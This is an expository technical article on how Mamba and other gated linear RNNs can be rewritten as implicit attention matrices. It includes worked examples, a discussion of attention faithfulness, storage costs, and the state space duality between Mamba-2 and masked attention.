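# Reading Mamba and gated linear RNNs as implicit attention matrices

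## Attention matrices and gated recurrences

Mamba is a neural network architecture for text and other sequences. Gu and Dao introduced it in *Mamba* (2023) as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer moves information between words by attention, which computes a table with one weight for every pair of words. Researchers have long read those tables as a rough picture of which words a model relied on. Mamba goes through the sequence step by step, carrying a memory of fixed size, and computes no such table. The same is true of RWKV, Griffin and other models that Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) group together as gated linear RNNs (recurrent neural networks) in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*.

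*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) shows that Mamba's step-by-step computation on any given input can be rewritten algebraically as a table of the same shape as a transformer's attention matrix. This table is called the model's implicit attention matrix, or hidden attention. Researchers can study it with tools built for transformers, but it is less clear whether it reveals what the model relied on.

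### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Image models use small square patches of a picture as tokens. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers called the token vector. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used vectors of 512 numbers. A channel is one coordinate of the vector, followed along the whole sequence. The vectors therefore form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each channel. Some operations combine numbers within a row and others combine numbers within a column, but only the column operations carry information from one token to another.

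Each layer of a model computes an update to the token vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Mamba has the same arrangement. A token's original vector therefore has a direct path to the end of the model that bypasses every layer. Methods that chain the matrices of successive layers, such as attention rollout, have to add a term for that path.

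### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies each token vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for token $i$. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, and uses the results to average the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

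Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make the gradient of the softmax (the exponential followed by the division) almost zero. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The layer enforces this with a causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their exponentials are zero.

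The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ form the attention matrix. Row $i$ corresponds to the token that receives information and column $j$ to the token that supplies it, so $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value vector in the output at token $i$. Every unmasked entry is positive because exponentials are positive. Each row sums to one because the denominator is the sum of the row's numerators. If the unmasked scores in a row are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

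A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrix. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head determines two separable things, which tokens to move information from and what to read from them and write elsewhere. The attention matrix covers only which tokens, so a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is nearly zero.

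Zimerman and colleagues count a layer as attention if it mixes tokens by a matrix, $Y = \alpha X$, that depends on the input $X$. The matrix does not need a softmax, and its weights can be negative or not sum to one. Mamba counts as attention under this broader definition.

### Linear recurrences and what gates add

A recurrence reaches earlier tokens by another route. Take a single channel, and let $x_t$ be its number at token $t$. In essentially the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the layer computes

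$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

The state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers that holds everything the recurrence keeps from past inputs. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how strongly the new input enters each of the $N$ entries, and $C_t$ combines the entries into one output number. In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal, so each entry decays at its own rate without mixing with the others. A layer with $D$ channels runs $D$ such recurrences side by side, so its state has $DN$ numbers in total.

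The recurrence is linear in the state. It computes $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ using only multiplication and addition, whereas a classical recurrent network also applies a nonlinear function. Layers of this form are called state space models. The early ones used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every token, which makes the layer equivalent to a convolution. How strongly one token affects a later one then depends only on the distance between them, so a filler word's influence fades at the same rate as a name's.

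Gu and Dao removed that restriction. In their selective state space model, S6 for short, linear projections of the current token vector produce $C_t$, a vector $\hat B_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$, which a function called softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps positive. The recurrence then uses

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t \approx \Delta_t \hat B_t ,$$

where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix that does not change with the input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystify Mamba in Vision*, read these formulas as two gates. The entries of $A$ are negative, so every decay factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. The factor $\Delta_t$ in front of the input acts as an input gate. One number therefore controls both how much a token writes and how much of the past it wipes out.

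Gu and Dao work out a small case in which this is easy to see. Let the state be a single number, with $A=-1$ and $\hat B=1$, and let $z_t$ be the projection of the token that sets the step size. Then $\Delta_t = \log(1+e^{z_t})$, and the decay is $\exp(-\Delta_t) = 1/(1+e^{z_t})$, which is one minus the logistic function of $z_t$. Their exact rule for $B_t$, of which the product above is an approximation, gives $1-\exp(-\Delta_t)$. Writing $g_t$ for the logistic function of $z_t$, the recurrence becomes

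$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t .$$

When $g_t = 0.9$, the step keeps a tenth of the old state and adds nine tenths of the new input, whereas a $g_t$ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. Older recurrent networks use the same gate, but here it is derived from a step size.

### The Mamba block

The recurrence is part of a larger block. Mamba stacks these blocks, with normalisation and a residual connection around each. In the first version, Mamba-1, the block does the following.

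1. An input projection turns the token vector of width $d$ into two vectors, $x$ and $z$, each usually of width $2d$. The recurrence works on the channels of $x$, so it has twice as many channels as the residual stream.
2. A short causal convolution runs along each channel of $x$ separately. It replaces each number with a weighted sum of that number and the few before it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba learns Markov chains, treats the result as a local memory.
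3. The SiLU activation multiplies each number by its own logistic function.
4. The selective scan computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the result and runs the recurrence from the first token to the last in every channel. A learned shortcut also adds a multiple of the current input directly to the output.
5. The gate multiplies the scan's output, number by number, by the SiLU of $z$.
6. An output projection brings the vector back to width $d$, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

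Only the convolution and the scan mix tokens. The projections, the activation and the gate act on each token separately, although they can rescale the scan's output.

The block's gate in step 5 differs from the gating inside the recurrence. Gu and Dao emphasize this difference and test it with Selective Copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler. A plain recurrence with fixed parameters reached 18.3% accuracy. Putting the same recurrence inside the Mamba block, with its multiplicative gate, raised this to 56.4%. A selective recurrence reached 97.0% without the block and 99.8% with it. The block's gate helps, but it cannot decide which earlier tokens stay in the state.

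Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 replaces the diagonal of $A_t$ with a single number shared across a head of typically 64 or 128 channels, whereas Mamba-1 gives every channel its own recurrence. Mamba-2 also computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ directly from the block's input, in parallel with $x$, and adds a normalisation step between the gate and the output projection.

### Why there is no map to read, and why people want one

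A transformer explicitly computes a weight between token 40 and token 3. In Mamba, step 40 uses the current input and the state from step 39, which sums what remains of token 3 and of every other earlier token, so no operation compares the two tokens directly. The states are also hard to access in practice, because Gu and Dao's implementation keeps them in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, discards them, and recomputes them as needed during training. The pairwise weights can still be recovered, because once the gate values are fixed for a given input, the output is a sum with one term for each earlier token.

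People want attention weights from these models for much the same reasons as from transformers. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and reported heads that seemed to follow sentence syntax. Elhage and colleagues traced some in-context learning in small transformers to particular heads. Ali and colleagues argue that the lack of comparable methods for Mamba makes it harder to debug and to use in socially sensitive settings, where someone may demand an explanation. Zimerman and colleagues add uses that have little to do with explanation, such as extracting rough object outlines from an image classifier or regularising a model during training.

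*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) examines whether Mamba works like a transformer internally. It adapts to Mamba a technique called attention knockout, which cuts the connection between chosen tokens and measures the effect on the output. Based on this and other interventions, it concludes that the two architectures recall facts in largely similar ways.

### Exact, plausible, faithful

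Three questions about an implicit attention map are easy to confuse: whether the algebra is exact, whether the map looks sensible, and whether it shows what the model used.

An implicit attention matrix is a correct rewriting of a layer for a given input if multiplying the matrix by that input gives the layer's output, up to rounding. This check is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the matrix explains anything. Researchers have argued for years about whether a transformer's own attention matrix does, even though that matrix is exact by construction.

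Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that learned attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They also showed that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic even when they reproduced the predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises the more practical objection that saliency methods exist specifically to score input tokens by importance, so it is unclear why anyone with that goal would use attention. Ali and colleagues concede that attention is not explanation, but proceed because transformer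 researchers use it widely anyway. That is a reason to build the tool for Mamba, but not a reason to think the objections don't apply to Mamba's maps.

The other two questions have standard names. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached that prediction.

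They also argue that people cannot judge whether a map is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. For the same reason, they reject comparison with human labels, which record what a model should have used. Ali and colleagues scored their image maps in two ways. They compared the maps with the true outline of the object, which on this view measures plausibility, however precise the score. They also blacked out the pixels that the map ranked highest and checked whether accuracy fell, which is at least an attempt to measure faithfulness.

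It is only an attempt, because such erasure tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies can disagree across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere. They would rather ask how faithful a map is for a particular model, task or region of the input space, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

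## How to unroll a selective scan into a matrix

Repeatedly substituting the recurrence into itself gives the implicit attention matrix. Ali and colleagues do this one channel at a time. This is exact because the channels of a Mamba-1 scan affect each other only through the gate values, which the derivation takes as given.

Let the state start at zero. The first two steps of the recurrence are then

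$$h_1 = B_1x_1, \qquad y_1 = C_1B_1x_1,$$

$$h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \qquad y_2 = C_2A_2B_1x_1 + C_2B_2x_2 .$$

Step 3 multiplies all of $h_2$ by $A_3$ and adds $B_3x_3$, step 4 multiplies the result by $A_4$, and so on. By step $i$, the input from token $j$ has gone through every decay from $A_{j+1}$ to $A_i$. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Big)B_j .$$

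Here $C_i$ is a row of $N$ numbers, each $A_k$ is an $N\times N$ diagonal matrix and $B_j$ is a column of $N$ numbers, so $\alpha_{ij}$ is a single number. When $j=i$, the product is empty and the weight is $C_iB_i$. $A_j$ does not appear in token $j$'s weight because it shrinks the old state before token $j$'s input is added. Tokens after $i$ have weight zero, so for a sequence of $L$ tokens the weights fill the lower triangle of an $L\times L$ matrix, and the scan becomes $y=\alpha x$. This is the scan-only matrix, which covers the recurrence but not the convolution, gate or projections around it.

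The contributions of earlier tokens separate into a sum only because the recurrence is linear in the state. The gates can depend on the tokens in any way, as long as we compute them first and then hold them fixed. A different sentence produces different gate values and so a different matrix.

### A query, a decay and a key

The next step is to put in Mamba's own gates, $A_k=\exp(\Delta_kA)$ and $B_j=\Delta_j\hat B_j$. Because $A$ is diagonal, the weight splits into one term for each of the $N$ state coordinates, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. Writing $a_m$ for the $m$-th diagonal entry of $A$, the weight becomes

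$$\alpha_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m]\;\exp\Big(a_m\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big)\;\Delta_j\hat B_j[m] .$$

Ali and colleagues published an equivalent formula at the ACL conference in 2025. The version in their 2024 preprint puts $A$ outside the exponential, so code that follows it will give wrong numbers.

$C_i$ can be read as a query, since it depends only on the receiving token $i$, and $\Delta_j\hat B_j$ as a key, since it depends only on the source token $j$. The exponential between them depends on every token from $j+1$ through $i$ and has no counterpart in softmax attention.

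The exponent measures distance in accumulated step size, not in tokens. Gu and Dao initialise the entries of $A$ at $-1, -2, \dots, -N$, so some coordinates decay much faster than others. If every token has a step size of 0.1, a coordinate with rate $-1$ keeps about 90% of its content per token and 14% after 20 tokens. A coordinate with rate $-16$ keeps about 20% per token and almost nothing after 20. But if those 20 tokens are filler with step sizes of 0.001, the fast coordinate still keeps 73%.

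Ali and colleagues use a counting task to show what the middle factor adds. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the length of the current run of ones. A recurrence whose state is a single number solves this if its decay is 1 at every one and 0 at every zero. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is then 1 when every token after $j$, up to and including $i$, is a one, and 0 otherwise. Ali and colleagues prove that a single softmax head with one number per token cannot solve the task, even for three tokens.

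The proof is correct but relies on two simplifications. First, it gives the attention head no position information, which real transformers add. The strings 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 require final outputs of 2 and 1, but a head without position information must return the same output for both, because the last token is the same and the earlier ones differ only in order. Second, the proof drops Mamba's step-size formulas, under which a decay can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. The proof is better evidence about the form of the weights than about what trained models can do.

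To make the formula easier to read, Ali and colleagues also replace softplus with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A token whose step-size projection is negative then neither writes to the state nor erases from it. This replacement helps with intuition but works poorly for computation. Gu and Dao initialise the step size between 0.001 and 0.1, and softplus produces values that small only when the projection is negative. ReLU would set the keys of all those tokens to zero.

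The decay can also make the weights less useful in practice. In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) wanted to speed up a model that combines attention and Mamba layers to answer questions about long videos. They did this by discarding the video tokens least relevant to the question. When they kept about a quarter of the tokens and ranked them in the Mamba layers by the absolute value of $\alpha_{ij}$, average accuracy fell by up to 8.1 points. When they ranked tokens by the match between query and key alone, without the decay, the largest loss in their main experiments was 2.3 points. They explain that in some layers the decay pushes the weights of early frames close to zero, however relevant the frames are. So a token's exact contribution at one layer was a poor guide to whether the model could do without it. Separating the match from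 the decay in this way requires all $N$ coordinates to decay at the same rate, as they do in Mamba-2 but not in Mamba-1.

### A three-token example

This example uses a state of two numbers and, for simplicity, one decay that applies to both. $A_1$ has no effect because the state starts at zero. The gate values and inputs are as follows.

| Token | Input $x$ | Decay $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
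| 1 | 2 | – | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Each weight is the dot product of a $C$ and a $B$, multiplied by the decays in between. For token 1's effect on token 3, the dot product of (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 1 and the decays are 0.5 and 0.8, so the weight is 0.4. For token 2's effect on token 3, the dot product of (1, −1) and (0, 1) is −1 and the only decay is 0.8, so the weight is −0.8. The full calculation is

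$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&-0.8&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The recurrence gives the same outputs. After token 1 the state is (2, 0), and $C_1$ reads out 2. Token 2 halves the state to (1, 0) and adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1), and $C_2$ reads out 2. Token 3 scales the state down to (0.8, 0.8) and adds (3, 3), giving (3.8, 3.8). $C_3$ subtracts the second entry from the first and reads out 0.

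The final output is zero even though two of the three tokens contribute to it. Token 1 adds 0.8 and token 2 subtracts 0.8. With the gates held fixed, removing token 1 would change the output to −0.8.

Token 3's own weight is zero for a different reason. It writes more to the state than the two earlier tokens combined, but it writes the same amount to both coordinates, and $C_3$ makes the two amounts cancel. The information is still in the state, and a fourth token with a different $C$ could read it, so a zero in row 3 describes only the output at token 3.

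A heat map can hide the cancellation between tokens 1 and 2. For their plots, Ali and colleagues take the absolute values of Mamba's weights and rescale them to a common range. In row 3 of this example, token 2 would look twice as important as token 1, and the plot would not show that their weights have opposite signs.

### Differences from softmax attention

Softmax weights are always positive, whereas the example has a negative one. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, write the weights in a way that makes the source of the sign visible. They assume that each channel $d$ has a single decay rate $-a_d$. Let $u_i$ be the full vector of scan inputs at token $i$, across all channels. Then

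$$\alpha^{(d)}_{ij}=\big(u_i^{\top}S\,u_j\big)\;\Delta_{d,j}\;\exp\Big(-a_d\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_{d,k}\Big),$$

where $S$ is a learned matrix that combines the projections for $B$ and $C$. The step size and the exponential are positive, so the sign comes entirely from $u_i^{\top}S\,u_j$. All channels share that factor. Under this assumption, they agree on the sign of a given pair of tokens and differ only in the size of the weight. In Mamba-1 the $N$ coordinates of a channel decay at different rates, so two channels can weight the coordinates differently and end up with opposite signs. The missing guarantee of positive weights also matters for theory. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing proofs about how token vectors evolve in deep transformers rely on it, and they had to develop another method for Mamba.

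Mamba's rows also need not sum to one. In the example they sum to 1, 1.5 and −0.4, so a weight of 0.4 does not mean a 40% share. In softmax attention, every visible token adds to the denominator, so an extra token at the start of the text lowers the weights of all the others. In the scan, $\alpha_{ij}$ depends only on the scan inputs from token $j$ to token $i$, so an extra token before $j$ changes $\alpha_{ij}$ only if it alters those inputs.

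The scalar gate that Gu and Dao derive from the step size is closer to softmax. Unrolling $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t$ gives token $j$ the weight $g_j\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}(1-g_k)$ in row $i$. These weights are never negative, and row $i$ sums to $1-\prod_{k=1}^{i}(1-g_k)$, which is less than one. Negative weights and larger row sums are possible only if the model also learns $B$ and $C$.

Finally, Mamba-1 has many more matrices than a transformer, because it has one per channel rather than one per head. Ali and colleagues compare the smallest Vision Mamba, an image model with 384 channels per layer, with DeiT-Tiny, an image transformer with 3 heads per layer. They count each channel as $N$ inner matrices, one for each state coordinate, so Vision Mamba has roughly $100N$ times as many matrices. Each channel does contain these inner matrices, but its output depends only on their sum. In the example,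 token 3's zero weight on itself is the sum of an inner weight of 1 and another of −1.

The channels share $C$ and $\hat B$ and differ only in $A$ and $\Delta$, so Ali and colleagues describe each channel's map as a variation on a common pattern.

### Why S4 has one matrix and Mamba has many

S4, the model that Gu and Dao extended, is one of the early state space models with fixed parameters. The product of decays is then a power, and the weight is

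$$\alpha_{ij}=C\,A^{\,i-j}B .$$

Every diagonal of the matrix is therefore constant. For example, if the state is a single number, with $A=0.5$ and $B=C=1$, the rows for any three-token input are (1), (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5, 1). The first column, (1, 0.5, 0.25), is the filter of the equivalent convolution. An S4 layer therefore has a token-by-token matrix, but its entries do not depend on the tokens, so it cannot show anything about a particular sentence.

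Ali and colleagues turn this into a theorem that sorts sequence layers by where the input enters:

- S4 and two of its variants, DSS and S5, mix tokens with fixed weights.
- GSS and Hyena also mix tokens with fixed weights, but multiply the result at each token by a gate that depends on the input.
- Mamba's S6 computes the mixing weights themselves from the input.

If a gate $g_i$ in GSS or Hyena multiplies the output at token $i$, each combined weight in row $i$ is $g_i$ times a fixed number, so it changes with the input. But the gate rescales the whole row at once. If token 3 has twice the weight of token 7 in that row for one sentence, it does for every sentence. In Mamba, by contrast, a large step size anywhere between tokens 3 and 7 can reduce token 3's weight to nearly zero without changing token 7's.

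The proof consists of writing out each layer's formula and checking which parts depend on the input. It shows that Mamba's matrix can vary with the input, but not how much it varies in a trained model, where the step sizes might be nearly constant. Ali and colleagues also hypothesize that input-dependent mixing is crucial for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but they do not test this.

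### Computing the matrix

To build the matrix for a real model, one runs the model on a text and records $x$, $\Delta$, $\hat B$ and $C$ at the scan. Here $x$ is the input to the scan, after the convolution and SiLU activation, not the input to the block.

The formula for $B_j$ needs care. Gu and Dao's paper gives an exact rule called zero-order hold, which treats the input as constant during each step. For a coordinate with rate $a$ it is

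$$B_j=\frac{\exp(\Delta_j a)-1}{a}\,\hat B_j .$$

*Mamba-3 Part 2*, a post on Tri Dao's website, says that Mamba's code uses this rule's $A_j=\exp(\Delta_jA)$ but takes the simpler $B_j=\Delta_j\hat B_j$ from the Euler method. *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, a post on the forum LessWrong, justifies the mixture by showing that the two formulas for $B_j$ agree when $\Delta_ja$ is small, but it isn't always small. With a step size of 0.1, the simpler formula gives a value 5% larger than the exact one at a rate of $-1$, and twice the exact one at a rate of $-16$. A matrix built from the paper's rule will therefore not match the output of a model that uses the code's rule.

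The decays are best accumulated as logarithms. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the step sizes up to token $i$. The decay from token $j$ to token $i$ in coordinate $m$ is then $\exp(a_m(s_i-s_j))$, so one running sum per channel is enough for all pairs. Dividing the running product of the decays at $i$ by its value at $j$ is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the product can underflow. With a rate of $-16$ and step sizes of 0.1, it rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point after about 65 tokens. From then on the division is zero by zero, even for neighbouring tokens whose true decay is 0.2.

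For pairs with $j>i$, the exponent is positive and its exponential can overflow, so the code should set those exponents to minus infinity first. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, another post on Dao's website, contains a version of the Mamba-2 algorithm in about 25 lines, including a function, `segsum`, that computes these sums over stretches of tokens.

The last step is to multiply the matrix by $x$ and compare the result with the scan's output, channel by channel and before the block's gate. A mismatch most likely comes from the learned shortcut. AWS's *Selective Scan Kernel API Reference*, which documents a version of the scan for Amazon's chips, lists it as an optional final operation that adds $D\,x$ to the output. Subtracting this term from the output or adding $D$ to the diagonal of the matrix accounts for the shortcut. If the error at every token is the same multiple of that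 token's input, the matrix is missing the shortcut. An error that is largest when step sizes are large suggests that the formula for $B_j$ is wrong.

### The cost of storing the matrices

The scan avoids ever storing a number for each pair of tokens, and unrolling it gives up that advantage. Mamba-2.8B, the largest language model in Gu and Dao's paper, is a useful example. The Hugging Face user xiuyul, in *mamba-2.8b-zephyr*, a fine-tuned version of it, lists 64 layers and token vectors of width 2,560. Gu and Dao always double the width inside the block, which gives 5,120 channels. For a text of 1,024 tokens, one layer then has

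$$5{,}120\times 1{,}024^2\approx 5.4\text{ billion weights},$$

or about 21 GB in 32-bit numbers. All 64 layers would need about 1.4 TB. Storing only the lower triangle halves this, and doubling the length of the text quadruples it. Keeping the inner matrices separate would multiply the total by $N$. Ali and colleagues name this quadratic growth as a main limitation of their method.

Many uses of the matrix need only one row, such as the weights behind the prediction at the last token. Ali and colleagues point out that computing a row doesn't require repeating the products of decays. The dot product of $C_i$ and $B_i$ is the weight of token $i$ itself. Multiplying $C_i$ by $A_i$ gives a vector whose dot product with $B_{i-1}$ is the weight of the token before. Each earlier token takes one more decay, applied to the stored vector, and one more dot product, so the work for a row grows in proportion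 to $L$ instead of $L^2$. For Mamba-2.8B at 1,024 tokens, the last row of every channel in a layer takes about 21 MB.

Attention rollout also needs the other rows, because it chains the layers together and information can reach the last token through any earlier one. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels before chaining them. A program that adds up this average one channel at a time needs to store only one matrix of about 4 MB per layer, although they note that processing the channels sequentially uses a GPU inefficiently.

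## When a state space model equals masked attention

For a text of 1,024 tokens, one channel's implicit attention matrix has about a million entries, half of them zero. With a state size of 16, the model generates this matrix from 16 decays, 16 entries of $B$ and 16 of $C$ per token, or about 49,000 numbers in all, so the matrix must contain a great deal of redundancy. Dao and Gu identified the form of this redundancy and used it to prove that some state space models compute exactly the same function as a form of attention. They call this result structured state space duality, or SSD.

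### What a small state does to the matrix

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. Dao and Gu call a lower-triangular matrix $N$-semiseparable if every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. They state in Theorem 3.5 that running a state space model with state size $N$ is the same as multiplying the input by an $N$-semiseparable matrix.

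To see why, pick a token $i$ and look at the block formed by rows $i$ and later and columns $i$ and earlier. For a row $r$ and a column $s$ in this block, the unrolled weight splits at $i$:

$$\alpha_{rs}=\big(C_rA_r\cdots A_{i+1}\big)\big(A_i\cdots A_{s+1}B_s\big).$$

The first bracket depends only on the row and the second only on the column, and each is a list of $N$ numbers. The block is therefore a matrix with $N$ columns times a matrix with $N$ rows, so its rank is at most $N$. The rank is limited because anything the tokens up to $i$ contribute to later outputs has to pass through $h_i$, which holds only $N$ numbers per channel. For 1,024 tokens and a state size of 16, the lower-left quarter of the matrix has 262,144 entries, but 16,384 numbers determine all of them.

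This limits what a single channel's map can look like. If $N=1$, the rows of the block are multiples of one another, so every later token weights the earlier tokens in the same proportions. If $N=16$, the later tokens can have at most 16 independent patterns of weights over the earlier ones, however long the text is, while a softmax head has no such limit.

Conversely, every $N$-semiseparable matrix comes from some recurrence with state size $N$. Dao and Gu take this result from the literature on structured matrices, and *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit construction. However, the recurrence may need full $N\times N$ matrices for $A_t$, whereas Mamba's are diagonal.

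### One decay per step

So far this is a fact about matrices, and nothing in it resembles attention. The resemblance appears when all $N$ coordinates of the state decay at the same rate, so that $A_t$ is a single number $a_t$ times the identity matrix. The decays then come out of the product:

$$\alpha_{ij}=(a_i\cdots a_{j+1})\;C_iB_j .$$

Following Dao and Gu, let $T$ now be the number of tokens and $L$ the $T\times T$ matrix of decay products, with $L_{ij}=a_i\cdots a_{j+1}$ below the diagonal, ones on it and zeros above. Stack the vectors $C_i$ as the rows of a matrix $C$ and the vectors $B_j$ as the rows of a matrix $B$. Then

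$$\alpha = L\circ(CB^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $CB^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, as in attention before the softmax. $L$ is a mask. Like the causal mask of a transformer, it removes later tokens, but it also shrinks the scores of earlier ones.

The three-token example from the unrolling has one decay per step, so it factors this way:

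$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&1&2\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&-0.8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the mask, the lower-left 2-by-2 block has rows (0.5, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). The second row is 0.8 times the first, so the block has rank 1, and the mask is 1-semiseparable. The same block of the full matrix has rows (0.5, 1) and (0.4, −0.8), which are not multiples of each other, so its rank is 2, the state size. The mask only scales the block's rows relative to each other, and any other difference between them comes from the query-key scores.

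Dao and Gu describe $L$ as a replacement for the position information that transformers add by hand. As in the unrolled scan, the distance between two tokens depends on the decays between them, not on the number of tokens.

Mamba-2 has this form, and all the channels in a head share one matrix, so a layer with 5,120 channels in heads of 64 has 80 matrices. By default the heads also share their $C$ and $\hat B$ projections, so their matrices use the same query-key scores and differ only in step sizes and decays. A transformer's heads usually each have their own queries and keys. Dao and Gu compared several ways of sharing these parameters at equal model and state size, and Mamba-2's default, carried over from Mamba-1, performed best.

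### Two ways of computing the same function

The formula gives a second way to run the model. The quadratic method builds $CB^{\top}$, multiplies it elementwise by the mask and applies the result to the inputs, as an attention layer would. The linear method runs the recurrence and never forms a $T\times T$ matrix. Both methods give the same output for any gate values, and therefore for every input, up to rounding.

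The two methods need different amounts of computation. For a head with $N=64$ and 64 channels, the quadratic method needs about 134 million multiplications to process 1,024 tokens. The recurrence needs about 13 million, three for each entry of the state at each token (one to decay it, one to write and one to read). For 64 tokens, the quadratic method needs fewer, roughly 0.5 million against 0.8 million. GPUs also run large matrix multiplications much faster than the small steps of a scan, which further favours the quadratic method.

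Dao and Gu therefore combine the two. They cut the text into chunks, each of which corresponds to a small block on the diagonal of the matrix, and compute these blocks with the quadratic form. The blocks below the diagonal connect different chunks and have rank at most $N$, so the algorithm computes one state per chunk and passes it on. They report that this runs 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba-1's scan and becomes faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of softmax attention, at about 2,000 tokens. Mamba-2 lacks separate decay rates because removing them made this speed possible, and Dao and Gu describe the change as a slight loss of expressive power.

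### From linear attention to structured masks

Dao and Gu also derive the duality from the attention side, starting from linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020. Linear attention drops the softmax, passes queries and keys through a fixed function, and uses their dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ as the weight. Without a mask, the layer computes $(QK^{\top})V$. Regrouping this as $Q(K^{\top}V)$ gives the same answer and avoids forming the $T\times T$ matrix.

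A causal mask seems to rule this out, because the entry-by-entry product comes between $QK^{\top}$ and $V$. Katharopoulos and colleagues found that a recurrence still works:

$$S_i=S_{i-1}+k_iv_i^{\top},\qquad y_i^{\top}=q_i^{\top}S_i .$$

The state $S_i$ is a matrix holding the sum of the products of keys and values seen so far. Dao and Gu titled their paper *Transformers are SSMs* in homage to the earlier work that showed "Transformers are RNNs". *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a post on Tri Dao's website, gives a short proof that, as far as its author knows, the original paper left out. The causal mask is a lower triangle of ones, and multiplying a sequence by it produces running sums, which take only one addition per token.

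Nothing in this proof requires the entries to be ones. It needs only a mask that can multiply a sequence in fewer than about $T^2$ steps. Dao and Gu call $Y=(L\circ QK^{\top})V$ with any such mask structured masked attention. Some of its members differ only in the mask:

| Entry of the mask for $j\le i$ | Model |
|---|---|
| $1$ | Linear attention |
| $\gamma^{\,i-j}$, with a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 | RetNet |
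| $a_i\cdots a_{j+1}$, with decays computed from the tokens | Mamba-2 |

With the third mask, the running sum becomes $S_i=a_iS_{i-1}+k_iv_i^{\top}$. This is Mamba-2's recurrence, with $C$ as the queries, $B$ as the keys and $x$ as the values. The derivations from the recurrence and from attention therefore lead to the same layer.

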